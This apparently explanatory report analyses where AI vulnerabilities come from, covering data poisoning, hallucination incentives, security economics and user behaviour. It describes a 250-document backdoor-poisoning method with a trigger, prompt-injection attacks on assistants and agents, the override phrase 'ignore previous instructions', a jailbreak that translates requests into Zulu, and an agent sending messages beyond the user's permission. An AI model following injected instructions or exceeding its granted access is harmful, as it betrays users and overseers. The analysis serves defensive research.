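Developers train large models on text from much of the public web, where almost anyone can publish, including people who want to poison the training data. The harmful behaviour a model learns from poisoned data is often a backdoor, meaning that the model acts normally until a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it.

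The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of a passage of normal text, then a trigger, then random words. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. To measure the effect, they gave the models normal passages with and without the trigger and compared how random the continuations were.

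A hundred documents did not reliably create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. For the smallest, they made up about 0.0035%. The attack worked about equally well despite this more than 20-fold difference, so the number of documents mattered much more than their share of the training data.

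The models in this experiment learned only to produce gibberish, which is harmless. The study doesn't establish whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as writing insecure code, or whether the pattern holds for today's much larger models. An attacker would also have to get the documents into a developer's training data, whereas the researchers could add them directly. The result is strong evidence that a large volume of clean data offers little protection, but it doesn't show how often poisoning succeeds in practice.

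### Made-up answers

A model produced the false citations in *Mata v. Avianca* without any attacker's involvement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training makes some errors of this kind statistically predictable.

Their argument links writing to a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if it classes a statement as true whenever it gives that statement a probability above some cut-off. A model that rarely wrote errors would give errors little probability, so it would also do well on the test. It follows that a model that must do badly on the test must also write errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound:

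rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors on the test − two corrections

The factor of two arises because false statements make up only half of the test. One correction is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the data. If both corrections are negligible and every method would get at least 10% of the statements wrong, the model will write errors at least 20% of the time.

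Some facts, such as birthdays and court citations, are hard to classify because they follow no pattern. A model can learn such a fact only by encountering it, and the share of facts that appear just once in the training data is a guide to how many it has never encountered. By this reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same kind of error can produce names of software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous when an attacker publishes packages under those names and users install them.

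The bound applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training, before developers teach it to behave as an assistant. They could then teach it to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Nine of the ten influential tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

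Figures that OpenAI published with the paper illustrate the effect. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold and set the penalty for errors to match it. At a threshold of 75%, a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose three. A guess that is right with probability *p* is then worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds 75%. This would remove the reward for wild guesses, but a model can still be confident and wrong. The argument about tests is also less complete than the mathematics, because a company such as OpenAI,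 where several of the researchers worked, can penalise false answers in its own training whatever the public tests reward.

### Signs of a technological origin

A single bad output is rarely enough to identify the source of a vulnerability. One useful sign that a weakness comes from the technology is that it persists when people use the system correctly. In the EchoLeak scenario, the employee only asked Copilot a question, which is what Copilot is for. The weakness can persist even when careful use prevents the harm. A lawyer who looks up every citation will keep a made-up case out of a brief, but the model will still have generated it.

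A vulnerability can come from the technology even when it takes an attacker to exploit it. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) places prompt injection under "misuse", together with deepfakes. This makes sense as a description of what the attacker does, but the attacker is exploiting a weakness already in the model, which cannot separate instructions from data.

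Another sign that a vulnerability comes from the technology is that it recurs across users and organisations. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was hijacked at least once, with attackers' success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some strategies worked on models from several developers. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four attacks to one shared flaw.

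When the same failure recurs across organisations, the cause may still be social conditions they share. Overworked lawyers at many firms fail to check citations, and competing companies may all rush out the same risky feature. Recurrence is stronger evidence of a technological cause when the organisations differ in their staff, budgets and motives, as when the same failure appears in a commercial product and in a university prototype built without time pressure.

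The best sign that a vulnerability comes from the technology is that it changes when a component changes but the users and the task stay the same. VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The difference must come from the model's surroundings, such as what it could see and do. VentureBeat also reported that extra safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through the chat itself, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

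*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 image classifiers and found that the training method made little difference to robustness, while the quality of data selection and the size of the model mattered more. An organisation that wants a more robust classifier would therefore do well to look at the data first.

This sign can mislead in two ways. Developers usually change many things between model versions, so a better score doesn't show which change helped. A new component can also prevent harm without removing the weakness. For example, an approval button could have kept the mailbox assistant from sending out the customer list, but the model would have remained just as easy to confuse.

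### Why repairs are often partial

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by replacing the faulty lines. For AI systems, Musser and colleagues distinguish such complete repairs from measures that only lower the risk. They expected organisations to be more likely to keep systems with known vulnerabilities online when complete repair is impossible. Many of the 31 classes of vulnerability that Alhajjar and colleagues describe can be only partly patched.

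One reason is that a vast number of inputs could trigger the weakness. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but David C points out that there are endless ways to rephrase it. Training on known attacks has a similar limit, because thousands of recorded attacks may be variations on one idea. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case where training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

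Attackers can also keep trying. In the graphical-interface tests of Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% within 200 attempts (57.1% with safeguards). If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The observed 78.6% suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so an average can hide a few weak spots that a patient attacker will find.

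Repairs can also make a system less accurate or less useful. Bunzel compared defended classifiers with undefended ones of the same architecture and found that the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from accessing outside emails in some settings. Using them makes Copilot safer but less useful for anyone whose work arrives by email. A chatbot that declines half of all factual questions will make fewer errors, but many customers will prefer one that answers.

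| Mechanism | What reduces the weakness | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Small input changes | Training on altered inputs | Many attacks still succeed, and accuracy on normal inputs usually falls |
| Prompt injection | Labels for outside text, training to ignore instructions in it, fewer permissions | The model can still be wrong about whose instructions to follow |
| Data poisoning | Checks on where data comes from, tests for suspicious behaviour | Nobody can test for every possible trigger, and removing the documents after training doesn't remove the habit |
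| Made-up answers | Access to reliable sources, credit for admitting ignorance | Confident errors, and fewer answers |

Test results on prompt injection have improved since David C wrote in December 2025 that it might never be completely mitigated. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This is substantial progress, but a model that failed in 2% of scenarios would still pass 129 randomly chosen ones about 7% of the time, and real attackers don't choose at random. Progress can also reverse. The *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking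 injections.

A system can be protected from a weakness that remains in its model. David C recommends ordinary software rules that limit what the model can do, whatever text it reads. One simple rule is that a model processing a stranger's message should have no more privileges than the stranger. A mailbox assistant built this way might still treat a fraudster's email as genuine, but it could not open the customer list. Such limits work roughly like a patch against harmful actions, but they don't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with a false citation.

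### Whether technical flaws are really design choices

Critics of technical explanations can reply that people chose the technology, and all four mechanisms offer good support for this. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that engineers intentionally make networks behave in nearly linear ways because this makes training easier. Developers choose to collect text from the open web without checking every page, and to use tests that reward guessing.

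The argument that vulnerabilities come from product decisions is strongest for EchoLeak. Willison (2025), a software developer, observed that the same type of attack had already worked on a dozen products. Each product had access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Machine learning does not require a product to have all three, and a company decides whether to add a way to send data out when the product already has the other two.

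A weakness is a developer's choice only if the developer could have known about it and had a workable alternative. In 2014 nobody had a method that made image classifiers resistant to attack without making them less accurate. Today a developer can choose a defended classifier and accept lower accuracy, so leaving one undefended is more of a choice than it was. The loss of accuracy varies, and Bunzel found two defended models that slightly outperformed their undefended counterparts. To guard against data poisoning, developers can check their sources more carefully, but no known method can rule out 250 poisoned documents among billions.

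A weakness that results from a design choice still has a technological origin, because the architecture produces it and changing the architecture or the permissions would reduce it. The objection adds a second contributing factor, the reason for the choice. For Copilot, an investigator would record the model's inability to separate instructions from data as a known technological factor, and the decision to let it read outside emails as a product decision. The technical record of EchoLeak contains almost no evidence of whether competition, a deadline or simple oversight led to that decision.

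## Identifying vulnerabilities that come from social and economic conditions

Risky design choices often have more to do with social and economic conditions than with engineering. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to a lack of technical measures. He expected problems wherever one party could protect a system but another suffers when it fails.

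The main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. A comparison of four countries can't rule out other differences, such as more active criminals. But it is hard to see why the banks that spent more would be less secure, unless they had little reason to find out which measures worked.

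Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. In an example Anderson takes from the economist Hal Varian, computer owners might pay $100 for software that protects them from attack, but they would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using their machines to attack Amazon. AI companies face similar choices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If an image generator produces fake nude pictures of real people, for example, those people suffer most of the harm.

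### How much security a company will buy

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model in 2002 that shows how large this effect can be. A company starts with a probability *v* of a breach and can spend an amount *z* to reduce it. In one version of the model, the remaining risk is:

probability of a breach = v / (αz + 1)

Here α measures how effective the spending is. If a breach would cost the company *L*, its total expected cost is the spending plus the remaining risk multiplied by *L*. This total is lowest when the last dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives:

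best spending z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that handles customer records, with a 50% chance of a serious breach. Let α be 2 per $1 million, so that the first $500,000 halves the risk. A breach would cost the company $10 million, but the total loss, including losses to its customers and others, would be $90 million.

| Loss that the company counts | Best spending | Remaining risk |
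|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Nothing | 50% |
| $10 million (its own loss) | $1.1 million | 16% |
| $90 million (everyone's loss) | $4.2 million | 5% |

Raising the budget from $1.1 million to $4.2 million would reduce everyone's expected loss by about $9.5 million, but the company's own by only about $1.1 million. A company that stops at $1.1 million may therefore fully understand the risk. The first row shows that spending nothing may even be rational. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) has a similar result for companies that deploy AI. They spend nothing on AI-specific defence if its expected benefit is below its cost.

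A company also has less incentive to reduce a weakness when doing so is more expensive. If security spending were only a tenth as effective (α = 0.2), a company that counted only its own $10 million loss would spend nothing, while one that counted the whole $90 million would spend $10 million. Developers can only partly repair many weaknesses in AI models, so the technical and economic origins of vulnerabilities can reinforce each other.

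The Gordon-Loeb model is a simplification. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out that it is static and treats the vulnerability and the loss as constants. Companies also rarely know their values. Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two kinds of risk curve they considered, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. So even a company that bears the whole loss should accept some risk, and a remaining weakness is not in itself evidence of bad incentives.

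### Buyers cannot see safety

Companies would have a reason to spend more if customers paid extra for safer products, but customers can rarely tell which products are safer. Anderson explains the consequence using the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Half the cars are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, similarly concludes that firms invest too little in security when clients cannot observe how much they invest.

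Buyers of AI agents can find very little public information about how safe they are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, using public information available up to the end of 2025. It has eight safety fields for each agent, and the researchers found no information for 135 of the 240. For 25 agents they found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing about tests by outsiders. They could fill in all eight fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, but only one each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI.

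These figures measure what companies publish, which may be less than what they do. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm attack its agents in a penetration test but published neither the method nor the results. The test may well have made the product safer, but a buyer can learn little from it about how HubSpot's agents compare with a competitor's.

Staufer and colleagues found that developers reported capability benchmarks for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for at most five. For most agents, developers published neither. This modest gap suggests that hidden quality is not the whole explanation. If it were, one would expect companies to publish plenty of evidence about capability, which helps to sell products, and little about safety.

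Independent evaluation could help, but it has an incentive problem of its own. Anderson describes a European scheme for certifying security products that made vendors pay for the evaluation. This gave them a reason to shop around for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions or charged the least. A certificate for an AI agent is therefore better evidence if the buyer, or someone acting for the buyer, chose the evaluator.

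### Which harms companies report to investors

Investors are entitled to more information than customers. Companies that register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to study whether companies treat harms from AI as risks to themselves. For 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Language models did most of the sorting, and human coders checked samples. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk at either point.

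Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk involved in the first incident but not the second.

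Companies that disclose many risks will match some incidents by chance, so the researchers tested whether chance could explain the gap. They randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year. After shuffling, 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 62% of system failures and 1% of harms to society in the real data. Chance could therefore explain much of the match for system failures, but not why so few harms to society had been disclosed earlier.

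This fits Anderson's argument, although securities law would produce part of the pattern by itself because it deals with risks to investors. The figures do not show that companies concealed anything. But the harms that companies report as financial risks are probably also the ones they have a financial reason to prevent. Fraud is an intermediate case. In many fraud incidents, outsiders misused a company's system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bore most of the loss, and companies had not disclosed the type of risk in 42% of fraud incidents, compared with 33% of system failures.

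The sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, and incidents that never reached the news. It also covers a period of rapid change, in which the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, however, the share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

### What bug bounties leave out

A bug bounty is a programme in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its products. Its rules show which flaws the company is willing to pay for. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. About 40% ran a bug bounty, while 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies, and those vendors treated some flaws very differently from others.

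| Type of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its design) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

Vendors nearly always accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. They are much less willing to pay for reports of false or harmful answers, which usually harm the user or a third party. This fits vendors' financial incentives, but there are also technical reasons for it. Google argues that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. Other vendors exclude problems that researchers can't reliably reproduce. Paying a bounty for every wrong answer from a chatbot would also be unreasonable.

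Some vendors still accept reports of excluded problems through a separate channel, without paying for them, and one programme is devoted to universal jailbreaks. Even so, the rules influence what outsiders look for. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most incidents concerned unsafe content, while vendors concentrated on technical flaws.

Resources and priorities may explain why some vendors have no reporting channel. Only 8% of model providers lacked one, compared with 68% of vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI vendors are young companies that put growth ahead of security. They also point out that outsiders may find it harder to reach data-science platforms than a public chatbot, which would make a reporting channel less urgent.

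### Competition and the time for testing

Testing delays a product, and customers may go to a competitor in the meantime. Anderson argued that this pressure is especially strong in information technology, where many products become more useful as more people adopt them and switching is expensive. A company that enters the market early can therefore keep its lead for years. This makes it rational to ship an insecure product and "get it right by version 3", as Anderson summarises the attitude.

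There is some evidence that competition has shortened safety testing at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that the company tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days to evaluate its later model o3. People involved described the testing as less thorough and short of resources, and said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

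The report is fairly credible because it draws on eight sources, although they were anonymous. But the length of testing is only a rough measure of its quality, because a company with better automated tests may need less time. To attribute a particular vulnerability in o3 to competition, an investigator would have to show that longer testing would probably have found it and that OpenAI shortened the tests because of its rivals.

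The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause shows that OpenAI thought a competitor's lack of safeguards might give it a reason to lower its own, but not that it has ever done so.

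Similar incentives affect research long before release. Musser and colleagues reported in 2023 that academics, companies and government researchers all had reasons to pursue small improvements in performance scores. By some counts, less than 1% of academic AI research dealt with attacks on machine learning. Many software libraries also favoured speed over security by default. For example, most used functions that attackers could exploit to prepare images for training, although safer functions were easy to use. A developer who noticed this after training would have to retrain much of the model. The weakness is technological, but if the default was chosen to win a speed comparison, that choice has a socioeconomic origin.

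### Many products, few models

Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Anderson's account of information markets helps explain this concentration. The first copy of a product is very expensive to make but further copies are cheap, which favours a few large suppliers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the cost of training a general-purpose model as the most notable barrier for new companies, and notes that start-ups often try to work with larger companies or sell themselves to them.

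When many companies use the same AI model, their systems are more likely to fail at the same time, even if no single product becomes less safe. Suppose that 100 companies each use an AI system that fails on 2% of days. If the failures are independent, about two systems fail on a typical day, and customers can turn to the other 98. If all the companies use the same model and it always fails for all of them together, all 100 systems fail on one day in 50 and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a disaster is more likely when the companies share a model. A company that picks the best model for its own purposes has little reason to take that risk into account.

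Buying AI models from different suppliers may reduce shared errors less than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

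Correlated errors matter to any organisation that uses one model to check another. Suppose each model is wrong about 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1%. If they always give the same wrong answers to the same questions, both will be wrong about 10%, and comparing their answers will reveal none of these errors. Market concentration is only one possible cause. Even in a competitive market, companies may train their models on much the same text from the web.

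### Weaker safeguards in smaller languages

Developers have to pay for safeguards in each language they want to cover. They need examples of harmful requests, people who can judge the answers, and tests that account for local expressions. Safety training in English carries over only partly to other languages. A language with few speakers online has little text to train on and usually brings in few paying customers, so a company that counts only its own losses will tend to spend less on safeguards for it.

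In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to put harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated GPT-4's answers back into English. By trying each request in several languages with little training data, they obtained harmful answers to 79% of the requests. The same requests in English succeeded less than 1% of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures don't describe current models, but they show how large the difference between languages can be within a single model.

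This weakness is partly technological, because a model cannot learn from text that does not exist. But a developer can also pay people to write and review examples in Zulu, and whether it does depends on its budget and priorities. Anyone with a translation program can exploit the weaker safeguards, so saving money on Zulu can also put speakers of other languages at risk.

### Signs of a socioeconomic origin

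A weakness probably has a socioeconomic origin if it varies with incentives or resources while the technique stays the same. The cash machines are a good example because the rules on liability differed between countries. Facebook's face recognition may be another. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut it down in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. The technology had not become more intrusive in those eight months, but its potential cost to Meta had become much clearer. The timing doesn't prove that the settlement was the reason, since Meta was also under pressure from the press and regulators.

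Another possible sign of a commercial decision is that a company had an affordable remedy and didn't use it, as in the Replit case, but the company may simply have overlooked it. Launch schedules, budgets and internal messages may show whether anyone considered the remedy and why they rejected it.

Contracts are also useful because they show who would have borne the loss. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents often leave safeguards to the businesses that use them. These businesses can't inspect the underlying model, and the platform can't foresee every use. If the contract then assigns all losses to the business, the platform has little financial reason to fix weaknesses that only it can reach. Anderson found the same mismatch at the banks.

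It is hard to isolate the effect of budgets by comparing rich and poor companies, because they also differ in their staff, their customers and the attackers they attract. A change in the law that affects only some companies gives a cleaner comparison, which is why researchers have studied laws that require companies to report data breaches. Incident counts based on news reports tend to miss socioeconomic causes, because the reports seldom mention budgets or contracts.

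The greatest risk in identifying these vulnerabilities is that incentives can be used to explain any failure, because almost every company has competitors and wants to save money. An incentive helps to explain a particular weakness only if a company with a different incentive would probably have avoided it.

### When markets make AI safer

Economic pressure does not always make products less safe. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 says that releasing a risky model can damage users' trust and a company's reputation, which may give companies a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. It also notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. In at least one case, OpenAI accepted a delay by halting the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, according to the headline of the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that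 Open AI has halted roll out*.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which competition encourages safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money. An agency that prevents such accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. It ignores the profits its rivals lose, so it invests more in safety than it would if the agencies were maximising their joint profit.

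However, more competition does not necessarily mean more safety. For example, if the firms' products are close substitutes (0.9 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the amount of safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that two competing firms would each aim for about 1.35 times as much safety data as would maximise their joint profit. Five firms would each aim for about twice as much as would maximise theirs, but about 21% less than each of the two firms, because each sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents.

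The provider, by contrast, may invest too little in safety, because its safety work benefits every firm that uses its AI model while its fees capture only part of that benefit. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that firms bear the losses from accidents. Competition improves safety in the model because the firms that bear these losses can also prevent them. If the losses fell on outsiders, preventing accidents would give a firm no advantage over its rivals. Tsoy's results are therefore closer to Anderson's than they first appear.

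Concentration among AI providers can also improve safety. In Tsoy's model, a provider gains more from safety work as it serves more firms, and it may do enough that the firms don't need to add any of their own. Large AI companies also published the most thorough safety information in the AI Agent Index, and Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can focus on a few models. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, it protected all of Copilot's customers at once. But a change that weakens a widely used model's safeguards can spread just as quickly to the products built on it.

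## Identifying vulnerabilities that come from how people use the system

Even a well-built product from a company with good incentives can cause harm if its safety depends on things people don't reliably do. Many AI systems rely on people to check answers, read warnings or choose safe settings. Five behaviours often defeat these safeguards: accepting output unchecked, approving an agent's requests by habit, giving an agent too much access, disclosing confidential data, and relying on a chatbot emotionally.

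### Accepting output unchecked

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a common explanation of automation bias, from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. Checking advice takes attention, which is limited, so people check less when they have a lot to think about. Language models may make this worse by presenting their advice with fluent explanations.

Training people to evaluate AI critically doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors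 in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap is harm caused by the AI. A doctor who ignored a wrong recommendation and then misdiagnosed the case alone would also lower the second group's score. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions twice, first alone and then with an AI assistant's answer and its sources in view. The assistant helped overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

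In 48 of these decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Developers add sources so that people can check an answer, but a plausible source may make people feel that they have already checked it.

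Published rates of automation bias can be hard to compare because studies calculate them differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or about 7%. That is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the dermatologists' rate would fall from 35% (17 of 48) to about 2%. Time pressure did not make the pathology experts follow wrong advice more often, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The effect of workload may be less simple than the common explanation suggests.

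### Approving an agent's requests by habit

Some agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. They accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

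People can have a high approval rate without being careless. If one command in 500 were dangerous, a user who read every request and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.8%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

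A study of 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During each session, a research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if approval becomes a habit. Testers who click quickly may also get through more requests, which could explain part of this decline.

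The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands. This is a serious problem for any safeguard that depends on human approval, including some that the law requires.

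Many users turn off some or all approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. With experience, people may pay less attention, but they may also learn when the agent is reliable.

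An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that the check could be worse for people who carefully review every action themselves, though the testers' results suggest that few people keep this up for long.

### Giving an agent too much access

OpenClaw is a popular AI agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer and can execute commands, read files and send messages. Its designers intended it for personal use on a local machine, but many installations soon became reachable from the public internet. In January 2026, a researcher discovered hundreds of exposed control interfaces (MITRE, 2026). By the end of that month, Censys had counted 21,639 exposed installations (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). In February, the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard counted more than 40,000, according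 to Techzine. The same firm later counted more than 135,000 (Constantinescu, 2026, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*).

These counts may use different methods, so they do not give a reliable growth rate. An attacker also cannot necessarily take over an exposed installation. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March that about 500,000 installations faced the internet and about 15,000 of them (3%) were directly exploitable through known flaws.

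It is unclear how far the owners were responsible, because sources disagree about OpenClaw's default settings. According to Censys, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use. If so, the owners or their hosting arrangements opened it to the internet. Techzine, citing SecurityScorecard, reports that OpenClaw accepts connections from any network by default. If that is correct, an owner who changed nothing could be exposed, and the weakness would come largely from the software.

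Both accounts could be true, but of different versions or installation methods. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to deliberate choices, cloud servers and misconfiguration of Docker, a tool for packaging and running software. An investigator can check a particular case by installing the same version in the same way and seeing which connections it accepts.

An agent can also have too much access even when it isn't visible from outside. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of OpenClaw security reports, found that access problems made up 35.3% of the weaknesses, more than any other category. One user had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, and complained that it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. A complaint like this doesn't show whether the user granted more access than they realised or the agent exceeded what they had granted.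 The category covers both, along with permissive defaults, so the 35.3% is not a measure of user error.

### Disclosing confidential data

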